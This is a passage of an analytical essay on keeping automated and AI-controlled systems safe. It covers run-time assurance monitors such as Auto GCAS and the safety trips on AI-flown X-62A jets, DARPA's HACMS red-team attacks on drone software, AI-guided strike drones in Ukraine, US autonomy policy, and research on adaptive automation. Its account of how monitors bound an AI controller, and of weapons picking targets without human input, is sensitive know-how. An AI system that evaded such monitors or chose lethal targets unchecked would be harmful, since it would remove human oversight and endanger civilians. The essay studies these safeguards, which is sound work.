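Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page gives the highest published count, crediting the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an older page by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. AFRL also says that three quarters of F-16 deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. That percentage is an estimate of what the system can do, and calculating its actual success rate would also require the number of equipped jets that hit the ground anyway.

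The saves are still good evidence, although both organisations helped create the system and have reason to praise it. Auto GCAS records data on every activation, so investigators can check whether a crash was really coming. Engineers had also flown more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in a 2010 test project, according to the US Air Force. Aviation Week reported in 2026 that the US Navy will fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

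Auto GCAS can fail along with the aircraft's other systems. Eleven seconds after taking off in South Korea, an F-16 lost part of its electrical power, and it later crashed. Investigators could not establish what caused the power failure. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in less than 30 seconds the jet lost both Auto GCAS and its inertial navigation system, which shows the pilot the horizon. The pilot therefore lost Auto GCAS's protection when he was most likely to become disoriented. Even with full power, Auto GCAS would have had to stay off, because without reliable navigation data it might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

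### From Simplex to run-time assurance

In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture for using a complicated controller that nobody can fully verify. It adds a simple controller that engineers can verify and a switch between the two. Simplex is a form of run-time assurance, the broader term for systems that check a controller's commands during operation and override the unsafe ones. Auto GCAS also fits this description, with the pilot as the unverified controller. So does the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that AI agents have flown since 2022.

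| Part | Auto GCAS | AI flights on the X-62A |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced controller | The pilot | An AI agent |
| Monitor | Compares the recovery path with the terrain | Checks more than 200 limits |
| Switching condition | The recovery path no longer clears the ground and buffer | The aircraft approaches a limit |
| Backup controller | Roll level and pull up | A stabilising routine, then a human pilot |

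The switching condition is the hard part. Let *A* be the set of allowed states, for example every combination of position and speed at which a vehicle has not hit anything. A state can be allowed and still hopeless, like that of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. Engineers therefore define a smaller set *S*, containing the states from which the backup can keep the vehicle safe for good:

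*S* = { *x* in *A* : φ(*t*; *x*) is in *A* for every *t* ≥ 0 }

Here φ(*t*; *x*) is the state the vehicle reaches if it starts at *x* and the backup controls it for time *t*. Before each command takes effect, the monitor calculates the next state the command would produce. If that state is in *S*, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup takes over while the vehicle is still in *S*.

A vehicle that starts in *S* can be proved never to leave it, because each step follows either a command that the monitor has checked or the backup, which by definition keeps the vehicle in *S*. The safety proof does not depend on how the advanced controller works, so engineers need not repeat it when they replace one neural network with another. Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless warn that run-time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the advanced controller.

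The proof holds only if the system starts inside *A*. A drone boat towed on a line shorter than the minimum distance it must keep from other objects starts outside *A*, so the guarantee does not apply.

### A braking example

A driverless truck is heading for a wall, and its backup is to brake at 5 metres per second squared. From a speed *v* it needs *v*²/(2 × 5) = *v*²/10 metres to stop, so it is in *S* if it is at least that far from the wall. The truck starts 45 metres away at 20 metres per second, and its advanced controller wrongly commands it to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The monitor checks ten times a second.

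| Time (seconds) | Distance to wall (metres) | Speed (metres per second) | Braking distance (metres) | In *S*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.00 | 20.0 | 40.00 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 42.99 | 20.2 | 40.80 | Yes |
| 0.2, if it kept accelerating | 40.96 | 20.4 | 41.62 | No |

At 0.1 seconds the monitor rejects the command to accelerate further, and the truck brakes and stops 2.19 metres short of the wall. If the monitor had intervened a tenth of a second later, the truck would have hit the wall at about 2.6 metres per second. The truck would have been almost 41 metres from the wall when the collision became inevitable.

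Suppose the road is wet and the brakes can slow the truck at only 4 metres per second squared. The monitor switches at the same moment as before, and the truck hits the wall at 8 metres per second, or 29 kilometres an hour. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes stronger braking than the truck has on a wet road.

Engineers could have assumed a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared from the beginning. The monitor would then allow 50 metres for the truck to stop from 20 metres per second, and would intervene earlier than necessary on dry days. The designers of Auto GCAS faced the same trade-off between safety buffers and nuisance interventions. Staff can measure braking in peacetime and keep the figure up to date, which supports the organisational view. But in combat an enemy may jam the navigation signal or damage the brakes, and no buffer covers every possibility.

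Engineers have found ways around some of the other difficulties. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system whose backup does not have to be verified in advance. A monitor checks each escape plan the backup proposes, and if a new plan fails, the vehicle follows the last one that passed.

When limits conflict, the system still needs a ranking to decide which one takes priority. One modular design that Hobbs and colleagues describe deals with the most critical danger first, so an aircraft about to hit the ground might avoid it by crossing a geofence, a boundary its software should keep it inside. That is plainly the right choice on a test range. If the geofence follows an international border in wartime, commanders might want a different manoeuvre, and somebody has to tell the engineers beforehand.

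### AI agents in the X-62A

The US Air Force Test Pilot School had tested flight controls on the X-62A for decades before AI agents first flew it, in 12 test flights in December 2022. The jet's "safety trips" date from the late 1990s, according to the aviation news service The Air Current, and the school left them unchanged for the AI. When the jet approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, found this "disconcerting" because things still seem to be getting worse for a moment. An official told AFRL that the trips let engineers fly a revised agent within hours. The team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software by the first dogfights.

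In September 2023, AI agents in the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, says that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off. This is encouraging, but it does not show how often the automatic trips intervened, because they are separate from the pilots' switch. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft would have covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, which is hardly enough time for a person to notice a mistake and press a switch.

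The agents also needed rules that fighter pilots take for granted. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents had no rule against overloading the airframe in early simulations, and that engineers added one before the live flights. Shield AI, one of the companies involved, lists a minimum height of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet among the criteria for stopping a fight in *Autonomy for the World*. Pilots still found the AI too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot, so engineers built a limit on closing speed into its training.

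A newer system avoids the sudden switch. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes blending the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre, which was given more weight as the X-62A neared a limit. A human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on g-force, height and position, and the system kept the aircraft within them in all 14 tests. The trial was demanding but small. A system that failed one test in ten would still have about a 23 per cent chance of passing all 14, so confidence in this one has to rest largely on the mathematics. A related paper, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), had a neural network give the commands instead of a person, but only in simulation.

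AI agents have since taken on other flying tasks. In the 2026 tests, they used live infrared data to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) describes a parallel programme that April, which tested rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. AI agents now also fly modified standard F-16s, in which a pilot can take back control with a switch, according to the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2026).

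In all these aircraft, the last backup is a person in the cockpit. If an uncrewed aircraft loses its link, nobody can take over, so its software must also finish the flight. For a proposed test of a neural network flying in formation, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) required a safety pilot ready to intervene at any time, as well as clear weather and scenarios planned in advance. The X-62A flights are therefore good evidence that simple limits can contain a complicated controller on a test range, but much weaker evidence that they can do so on a drone alone over a battlefield.

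### What a proof can and cannot show

A well-designed monitor can still fail if its code has a bug or an attacker can rewrite it. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) addressed that problem with formal methods, in which engineers state mathematically what software must do and a computer checks a proof that it does it.

DARPA first had its "Red Team" of professional hackers attack the vehicles. The hackers took over a small quadcopter in flight, and later the flight computer of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. Researchers then rewrote critical software and isolated it from the rest. In the next round the hackers had six weeks, the source code and full control of the part of the computer that ran the camera. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that they could wreck the camera software but could not break out of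 that part. DARPA's *HACMS* case study says that the hackers failed again with the helicopter in flight and two test pilots aboard.

The researchers later added a geofence whose code they had proved correct. Neither a maintenance worker who loaded malicious software nor an infected camera could make the helicopter leave its permitted zone. This result is valuable for a fallback because the limit holds even when an enemy has compromised other software on board.

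Such proofs take a lot of work. The programme relied on seL4, the small core of an operating system, with about 10,000 lines of code. Its developers spent two person-years designing and writing it and another eleven proving it correct. The proof is about 480,000 lines long.

The proofs also depend on their assumptions. Fisher and colleagues cite CompCert, a program that translates source code into machine instructions and has a proof of correctness. Testers still found bugs in a part the proof did not cover and in CompCert's description of the hardware. HACMS assumed that the hardware worked. Its researchers proved that the quadcopter would eventually act on every valid message that reached it, but could not prove that messages would get through a jammer.

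Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it is the right system for the job. A proof can do only the first, so it could have caught the Fire Scout's fault in 2010 if someone had written down that the return routine must always run once the link has been lost for long enough. In 2003, Patriot's software classified the Tornado as specified, so a proof could not have saved the jet.

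### Why the ground is easier to specify than a lawful target

The rule "stay above the terrain" requires the aircraft's height to exceed the height of the ground plus a buffer. Instruments can measure the aircraft's height, and a map supplies the ground's. The ground is not disguised as something else, and almost no pilot wants to hit it. After a flight, engineers can use the recorded data to work out whether a recovery was necessary, and adjust the system.

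Whether someone is a lawful target may depend on facts that no sensor measures directly, such as whether a fighter is trying to surrender. The law also forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. That advantage depends on the commander's plan, so a lawful strike can become unlawful within hours. Opponents have good reason to look like civilians, and nobody may ever learn who was in a building that a missile destroyed. Without reliable answers about who was a lawful target, engineers cannot tune a rule for attacking people as they tuned the 1.5-second criterion. A false alarm from a weapon's classifier can also kill someone, whereas one from Auto GCAS usually spoils a manoeuvre.

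Run-time assurance can still restrain a weapon whose targets are hard to specify. Software can measure area, time and the number of shots, which are among the things the ICRC wants to limit for autonomous weapons. A monitor could enforce these limits after the link fails, often by making the weapon hold fire. As in the braking example, it must act early enough: a munition that needs 400 metres to turn round must start turning at least 400 metres before the boundary. But a munition that obeys all these limits may still hit a school bus inside the permitted area.

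Holding fire is also not always safe. If a missile is approaching a ship and the ship's weapons do nothing, the crew may die, so there may be no fallback that keeps everyone out of danger. Such a missile is among the easier targets to specify, because its speed and path are measurable and few civilian objects move like it. Even so, before the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, Patriot's software detected a ballistic missile that did not exist.

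## Is a decision made before the link fails still human control?

When jamming cuts an armed drone off from its operator, the software follows a stored rule, even if that rule is only to stop the motors. The drone can abort the attack, wait for the link to come back, return to base, destroy itself, or carry on and strike.

Each response to a lost link has drawbacks. A small attack drone that waits near its target drains its battery within range of the jammer. One that returns brings a live warhead back to its crew, and its return routine may fail, as the Fire Scout's did. Aborting or self-destructing usually wastes the drone, and the explosive may land somewhere nobody chose. Jammers often stand close to whatever they protect, so the link tends to fail near the target, where continuing the attack is most tempting.

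In an article for the Modern War Institute, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett, a US Army intelligence officer, suggests combining preset search tasks with human decisions on strikes. In his hypothetical example, reconnaissance drones that lose their links search listed areas for listed enemy equipment, following instructions their unit loaded before launch. A drone that finds something flies back towards its operator until the link returns, then reports the position so that people can order a strike. People still decide whether to attack, but the target may have moved by then.

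A weapon that carries on after losing its link may finish an attack on a target the operator has already picked, or look for a new one. In Scharre's terms, the first is fail-safe and the second is fail-deadly. Most of the drones now striking through jamming in Ukraine seem to be finishing attacks on targets an operator picked.

### How a locked-on drone finishes its attack

The operator flies the drone by video until a target comes into view, then marks it on the screen. In a typical image tracker, the software stores the appearance of the marked patch, finds it in each frame and steers towards it. The tracking doesn't need a radio link, so if the link fails, the drone flies on as it would have otherwise, but the operator can no longer see the video or call off the attack.

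A drone's own movements can break its link, as jamming can. In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, describes the US-designed Hornet. It communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and sharp turns or a steep dive can break the connection, so the attack itself may cut the operator off.

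Some pilots hand control to software before they lose the link. The AI Incident Database has an account of an attack in Borysivka, where Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary quadcopters. For the third attempt, a Ukrainian pilot called Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. His navigator compared the camera image with a digital map and agreed with Lipa that they had found the right building. In another copy of the account, *Ukranian Drones*, Lipa then flipped a switch and handed the drone over to its software while the link was still working.

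Such attacks have quickly become common. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* quotes a finding from mid-2025 that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale. That June, Ukrainian drones hidden in lorries attacked Russian air bases, and 24 Канал says that those that lost their signal followed a programmed route and hit the targets set for them. A year later, Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reported that AI guidance had spread first to short-range quadcopters and then to fixed-wing drones that hunt supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, cites 130 strikes by these longer-range drones on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. Russia has its own versions, and the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here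 Yet* mentions one, the Tyuvik, whose developers say it strikes on its own once operators have determined the target.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says that target recognition now works at about 1 kilometre on average in combat, or 2 kilometres in the best conditions, up from 300 metres. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* gives a range of only 300 to 500 metres for the Hornet's cameras.

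CSIS also says that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. If one in five manually flown attacks hits, for example, the rate would rise to between 60 and 80 per cent. The gain must depend on how heavy the jamming is, since a pilot with a clear signal needs less help. A higher hit rate also doesn't show that the operator marked the right object. The software makes mistakes too, and Militarnyi mentions reports of misses because the automatic lock ignored small obstacles.

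### What can change between lock-on and impact

Suppose an operator locks a drone on to an army lorry 1,000 metres away, and the link fails at that moment. The drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, or 27.8 metres per second. If the lorry is parked, the drone reaches it in 36 seconds.

Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 50 metres in that time. If fragments are dangerous within 15 metres of the lorry, anyone on foot within 65 metres at lock-on could be in danger by the time the drone arrives. The operator would therefore need to check everyone within 65 metres, an area about 19 times as large as the 15-metre circle.

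A moving lorry makes the problem worse. If it drives away at 50 kilometres an hour, the drone gains only 13.9 metres on it each second and needs 72 seconds to catch up. By then the lorry has gone another kilometre.

| Distance at lock-on (metres) | Time to reach a parked lorry (seconds) | Distance someone walks in that time (metres) | Time to catch a lorry driving away (seconds) | Distance that lorry drives (metres) |
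|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 14 | 20 | 29 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 50 | 72 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 72 | 101 | 144 | 2,000 |

If the tracker works, the drone hits the lorry the operator chose. But the lorry was on an open road when the operator chose it, and it may now be passing a queue of people outside a bakery. It may also have stopped to pick up wounded soldiers, or its crew may have climbed out with their hands up. A simple tracker has no rule for these changes because it only locates the lorry.

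Even 14 seconds would be useful to an operator who could still see the picture. An F-15E officer steered a weapon away from a church in Serbia with three seconds left.

Programmers can limit the damage a drone does without a link by setting a time limit on its attack. If the drone aborts its attack 40 seconds after lock-on, it will still hit a parked lorry from 1,000 metres but will abandon one that is driving away. Somebody has to choose beforehand where it can crash harmlessly after aborting.

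### Drones that also pick the target

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing three civilians. According to Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), Ukrainian commanders and forensic experts concluded from the wreckage that people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. They also concluded that, once it was close, its software picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone never reached the target because it failed to steer round a building, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

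This drone apparently never had a link that could fail. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. Investigators also found a small Nvidia computer with unencrypted terrain images, and code that showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack. Most of this information comes from one side in the war, but reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were.

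The deaths are weak evidence of how well the software recognises targets, since the drone crashed before it reached one. People had already made the worst decision, to attack a petrol station. Still, nobody could call the drone off when one of the victims, a 19-year-old student, ran for her life. A pilot watching through the camera could have, though one willing to bomb a petrol station might not have tried.

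*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop. Ukraine may have killed soldiers this way earlier. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises a New Scientist report about a test two years earlier, in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. In Small Wars Journal's retelling (2026), ten drones cut their own communications link, searched for targets and struck with no human input into the final decision. Toggweiler's *Ukraine* says that they killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a lorry. Small Wars Journal traces the claim to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, and one insider's account is weak evidence for such an important event.

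For drones in regular use, it is often unclear where the operator's choice ends. Zhluktenko says people still choose the targets and Ukrainian drones are not yet fully autonomous weapons. Ukrainian soldiers told Radio Europa Liberă much the same in October (*Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA*, 2026). But LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) cites soldiers who say the Bumblebee can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. The Hornet can reportedly identify targets automatically before it strikes, but according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, it is very hard to establish what part AI plays in the decision. The manufacturer declined to comment on how the drone is piloted.

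### The sentence that disappeared from the US directive

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to plan for "degraded or lost communications". In that event, the weapon must not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

The sentence allowed a locked-on drone to finish its attack because the operator had selected the target. It barred drones that find new targets unless they passed senior review.

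The 2023 version has no such sentence. Instead, the Department of Defense relies on its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon and on senior review of any weapon with a mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing its link has such a mode, so it needs senior approval unless another exemption applies.

| What the drone does when the link fails | 2012 version | 2023 version |
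|---|---|---|
| Finishes its attack on a tank that the operator selected | Allowed without senior review | Allowed without senior review |
| Attacks a particular tank formation that the operator selected | Allowed without senior review | Allowed without senior review |
| Looks for any tank of a stored model | Breaks the lost-link rule; needs senior approval | Counts as an autonomous mode; needs senior approval |
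| Picks a new target because of a design flaw | Breaks the lost-link rule | Not an intended mode; only the general rules on testing and failures apply |

The last row shows the main difference. The old sentence gave designers a specific duty, which testers could check by cutting the link and seeing whether the weapon picked a new target. The new text covers what the weapon is intended to do, and a flaw that makes it pick a new target is unintended. Testers should still look for such a flaw, because the directive requires them to show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who takes countermeasures, but the text doesn't specifically require them to test what happens when the link is cut.

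The directive gives no reason for the deletion. Officials may have thought the sentence redundant, and it nearly was for deliberate designs. The new version's rule for breaking off an engagement is stricter, because it covers area as well as time. Under the new version, acquisition rules should also require written records of why a weapon is exempt from review. However, the 2012 waiver for urgent needs expressly left the legal review in place. The 2023 waiver clause omits that statement, although a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews. The rewrite that the White House ordered in 2026 could change any of this.

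Neither version requires the operator to lock on before the link fails. Both count some homing munitions as semi-autonomous even though they find their targets only after launch. Their users must follow procedures that maximize the likelihood that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. An American drone built like the Molniya might also qualify, if its operator had selected the tanks at one site and expected no others nearby. Whether it was lawful to attack those tanks is a separate question. The definition covers both Lipa, who saw the building on his screen, and someone who typed in a location hours earlier and hoped that the right object would be there.

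### Is lock-on the whole decision?

A gunner can't call back an artillery shell, yet few people would say the shell is outside human control. On the delegation view, lock-on is the same kind of act, but more accurate. The operator has seen the target, judged it and committed the weapon, and the software carries out that decision. Without the software, a jammed drone might fall on a house that nobody meant to hit.

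The comparison with artillery is good only if the lorry is parked. A shell lands near the place its gunner chose, so the gunner can consider beforehand who lives there. If the lorry moves, the drone's tracker follows it, and the operator may know nothing about the place where the drone explodes.

Those who think that the power to cancel is part of the decision can cite Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians that binds Russia and Ukraine but not the United States. It requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Defenders of lock-on can reply that nothing becomes apparent to an operator whose screen has gone blank. That is a fair reading of the words, but it would give armies a reason to choose weapons that keep operators from learning that an attack should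 be cancelled. The treaty also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when they choose their weapons, so it matters whether a drone with a better link was available.

A decision made before the link fails is sometimes still human control. Whether the operator keeps the power to cancel depends partly on the choice of equipment, not only on the enemy. Fibre-optic drones trail a thin cable that no jammer can block, so the operator can steer away until the last moment. The cable adds weight and can snag or break, so commanders can't use it for everything.

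Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, would no longer rely on human approval of each attack as the main safeguard. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), he calls the requirement "effectively dead". He describes a belt 15 to 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where jamming routinely cuts links, and where the operator's role often ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres from impact. Even where links survive, operators report more engagements than they can meaningfully review. He argues that when an operator approves a computer's suggestions within seconds, the approval is often only a formality.

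Carey would have commanders make two slower decisions instead. First, they would choose the drone's program, meaning the types of target it may attack, its engagement rules and its level of autonomy. Second, they would divide the battlefield into cells, rate the risk to civilians and friendly troops in each, and set how much autonomy a drone may use there and for how long. The drone carries the map, so it can change its behaviour at a boundary without a link. When a time window closes, it drops to its most restrictive mode. In the lorry example, a boundary round the village would end the chase if the drone knew its own position. Carey allows for navigation errors and would not certify a drone for autonomous attacks in a cell where its position could be too uncertain.

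The map would be a useful addition to lock-on but a poor replacement for it. Lipa and his navigator picked one building, whereas nobody picks a specific target in a cell that Carey's commander rates as low-risk, and the result depends on whether the staff were right that no civilians were there. Carey admits that keeping the map accurate as the battle moves is "the real work". Under his scheme, investigators could at least find out who drew each boundary and when, which fits the organisational view better than a general claim that people designed the weapon.

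Carey goes too far when he writes that a safeguard which works only in ideal conditions is worse than none. The power to cancel saved a church in 1999, in a war with plenty of jamming. That power becomes dangerous only if commanders rely on it where the link will probably fail.

The value of being able to cancel depends on the attack. A drone that locks on to an armoured vehicle from 400 metres, in a belt that most civilians have left, gives the operator about 14 seconds to cancel, and little is likely to happen in that time. A drone that searches for lorries 100 miles behind the front may be flying over roads that civilians use every day. Lock-on is almost the whole decision in the first case but not in the second, and the second kind of attack is the one that spread in 2026.

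### Perimeter, a fallback for losing the government

The Soviet Union built a lost-link routine for nuclear war. Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, was meant to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the leadership or cut it off from its missiles. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it worked. In a crisis, the leadership could switch the system on. It then used sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and checked whether the links to the high command still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit the launch order to the surviving nuclear missiles.

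People therefore remained involved, both in the leadership that switched Perimeter on and in the bunker. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. They evidently thought a decision made before the link failed was not enough on its own, even for a deterrent that depended on the threat being carried out.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, thought someone in the bunker might refuse to launch because half the world would already be in ruins. But the officers would have had only a few instruments to go by and nobody left to ask, and they had trained to follow the procedure.

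## Do operators keep track of autonomy that changes level?

Perimeter would have transferred authority once, in an unmistakable crisis. A system with adaptive autonomy may shift work between its operator and its software several times an hour. The operator has to notice each shift to know what the system will do next.

Adaptive autonomy may be worth that burden because an operator's workload varies. Someone who supervises five drone boats may have nothing to do for an hour and then get three alarms at once. The alarms will overwhelm her if the software always does little, and her attention will drift if it always does a lot. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* argues that too little work can be as disastrous as too much, and that the software should keep people within a "proper" workload range by doing more when they are busy and less when they are not. Handing work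 back also keeps operators' skills in use.

### What makes the level change

Some systems change their level of autonomy when a particular event occurs. For example, an aircraft's software might switch on all its defences at the start of a certain kind of attack. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, point out that event triggers work only if planners foresee the event, and that the triggers fire whether or not the operator needs help.

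Other systems can track the operator's performance, or estimate her workload from physiological signals such as heart rate, and change the level of autonomy when the measure crosses a threshold. It is hard to choose a measure that reflects her present workload. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) reports two studies in which a total of 34 people monitored simulated drone swarms that grew or shrank between episodes. Small changes in swarm size made little difference to how well people performed, but the workload they reported depended on the direction and size of the change. A trigger based on reported workload could therefore change the level of autonomy when the operator is coping well.

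The operator can also change the level of autonomy herself, as a pilot does when switching an autopilot on or off. *What to Automate* (2013) calls this adaptable automation, to distinguish it from adaptive automation, in which the system makes the change. Perceptronics Solutions (2007) compares adaptable automation to a supervisor choosing when to give tasks to a subordinate.

### Mode confusion

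At the imaginary patrol boat's middle level of autonomy, a click on the chart adds a point to its route, but at the highest level the same click marks the centre of an area to search. If the software has raised the level without the operator noticing, she may click beside a reef to mark a turn, and the boat will start searching the water around the reef.

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the current one. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in the textbook on accidents *Behind Human Error*, attributes such errors to both the person and the machine. They occur when a user has lost track of the mode and the system interprets the same input differently in different modes.

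The classic research on mode confusion studied airline pilots. In the early 1990s, psychologists collected pilots' reports of trouble with the flight management system, a computer that can fly a stored route and control height and speed. They also watched pilots learn to use it, then put twenty experienced pilots through a simulated flight designed to expose gaps in their knowledge. The pilots could operate the system in ordinary situations but had trouble following what it was doing in unusual ones, especially when time was short. Some modes changed without a command from the crew. An earlier researcher had found that crews in such cockpits most often asked what the computer was doing, why it had done that and what it would do next.

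The researchers found that pilots frequently lost track of cockpit automation when moving between its intermediate levels, although discussions often concentrated on the switch from automatic to manual flight. Changes between intermediate levels tended to come during climb and descent, when the crew were already busy. Adaptive autonomy deliberately adds such changes, and makes them when the operator has the least attention to spare.

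Airline pilots are thoroughly trained, so their difficulties partly support the displacement view. But the displays were poor, with information about the computer's status scattered over several screens, and pilots had to put it together in their heads. So the study doesn't show that operators lose track even with good displays.

Military crews make the same kind of error. In 2003, the Patriot director who ordered launchers to "ready" had lost track of the system's mode. In 2025, the towed drone boat surprised the people around it when it entered autonomous mode.

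### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why operators may do badly even when they know that a task is theirs. Designers leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. The machine does the routine work on which operators used to practise, so their skills decline. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

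Operators who take over suddenly also lack a current picture of the process, so they have to act on very little information. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Closer monitoring beforehand doesn't solve the problem, because even highly motivated people can stay attentive for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training.

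Adaptive autonomy solves part of this, since an operator who regularly gets work back stays in practice. But Bainbridge also anticipated problems with it. She cites research showing that people must know which tasks the computer is handling and need time to shift from monitoring to controlling. She also cites a finding that operators let the computer assign the work when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. If that is typical, operators may resist the computer's help when designers expect them to want it.

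Her paper reviews other people's experiments, mostly on industrial plants and cockpits. Later researchers tested adaptive automation on people supervising uncrewed vehicles.

### An experiment with a drone and a ground robot

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser had sixteen young adults each complete twelve simulated five-minute missions. Participants identified targets found by a drone, steered a ground robot past obstacles, answered radio calls and watched a map for units that changed position. They had six seconds to deal with each target.

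In the manual condition, participants did everything themselves. In the "static" condition, target-recognition software took over identification halfway through every mission. In the "adaptive" condition, it took over halfway only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map so far. A message announced that the software was available. The table gives results for the second half of the missions, except for workload, which participants rated for the whole mission.

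| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, as rated by participants (out of 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Automation clearly helped. Adaptive automation produced better results than static automation on map changes and workload, but the difference on the questions was not statistically significant. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the extra gain to giving people help when they needed it.

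Their own data make that explanation doubtful. Participants flew 64 adaptive missions, four each, and the software took over in 60 of them. In those 60, people got the same help at about the same moment as in the static condition. The researchers also got the same results when they excluded the participants who had not received the help. So adaptive automation outscored static automation even among people who got practically the same help from both. The gap may be due to chance or an unreported difference in procedure, but it can hardly come from tailoring the help to the person.

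Once the software had taken over identifying targets, it also never handed the work back before the mission ended. The experiment is therefore good evidence that announced help with target recognition frees attention for other tasks, but it did not test whether people cope when the help stops.

### The price of more automation

A 2014 meta-analysis covers what happens when automated help stops. It combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, using a rank correlation that runs from +1 (more automation always goes with a higher score) to −1 (more automation always goes with a lower one).

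| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation thus improved performance when systems worked normally and worsened it after a failure, much as Bainbridge had predicted. The harm seemed greatest when software went from analysing information to choosing actions. In experiments that included this step, the correlation between automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. That figure is less reliable than it looks because only two of the six experiments tested a return to manual work.

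At least one experiment on adaptive automation found no penalty. In a simulated control task, David Kaber and Mica Endsley found in 2004 that participants' awareness rose slightly with the degree of automation. Performance after a return to manual work showed no trend.

Most of the experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. This is a good reason not to treat −0.34 as a forecast for a warship. Still, the airline research, which involved experienced professionals and a complex system, points the same way as the experiments.

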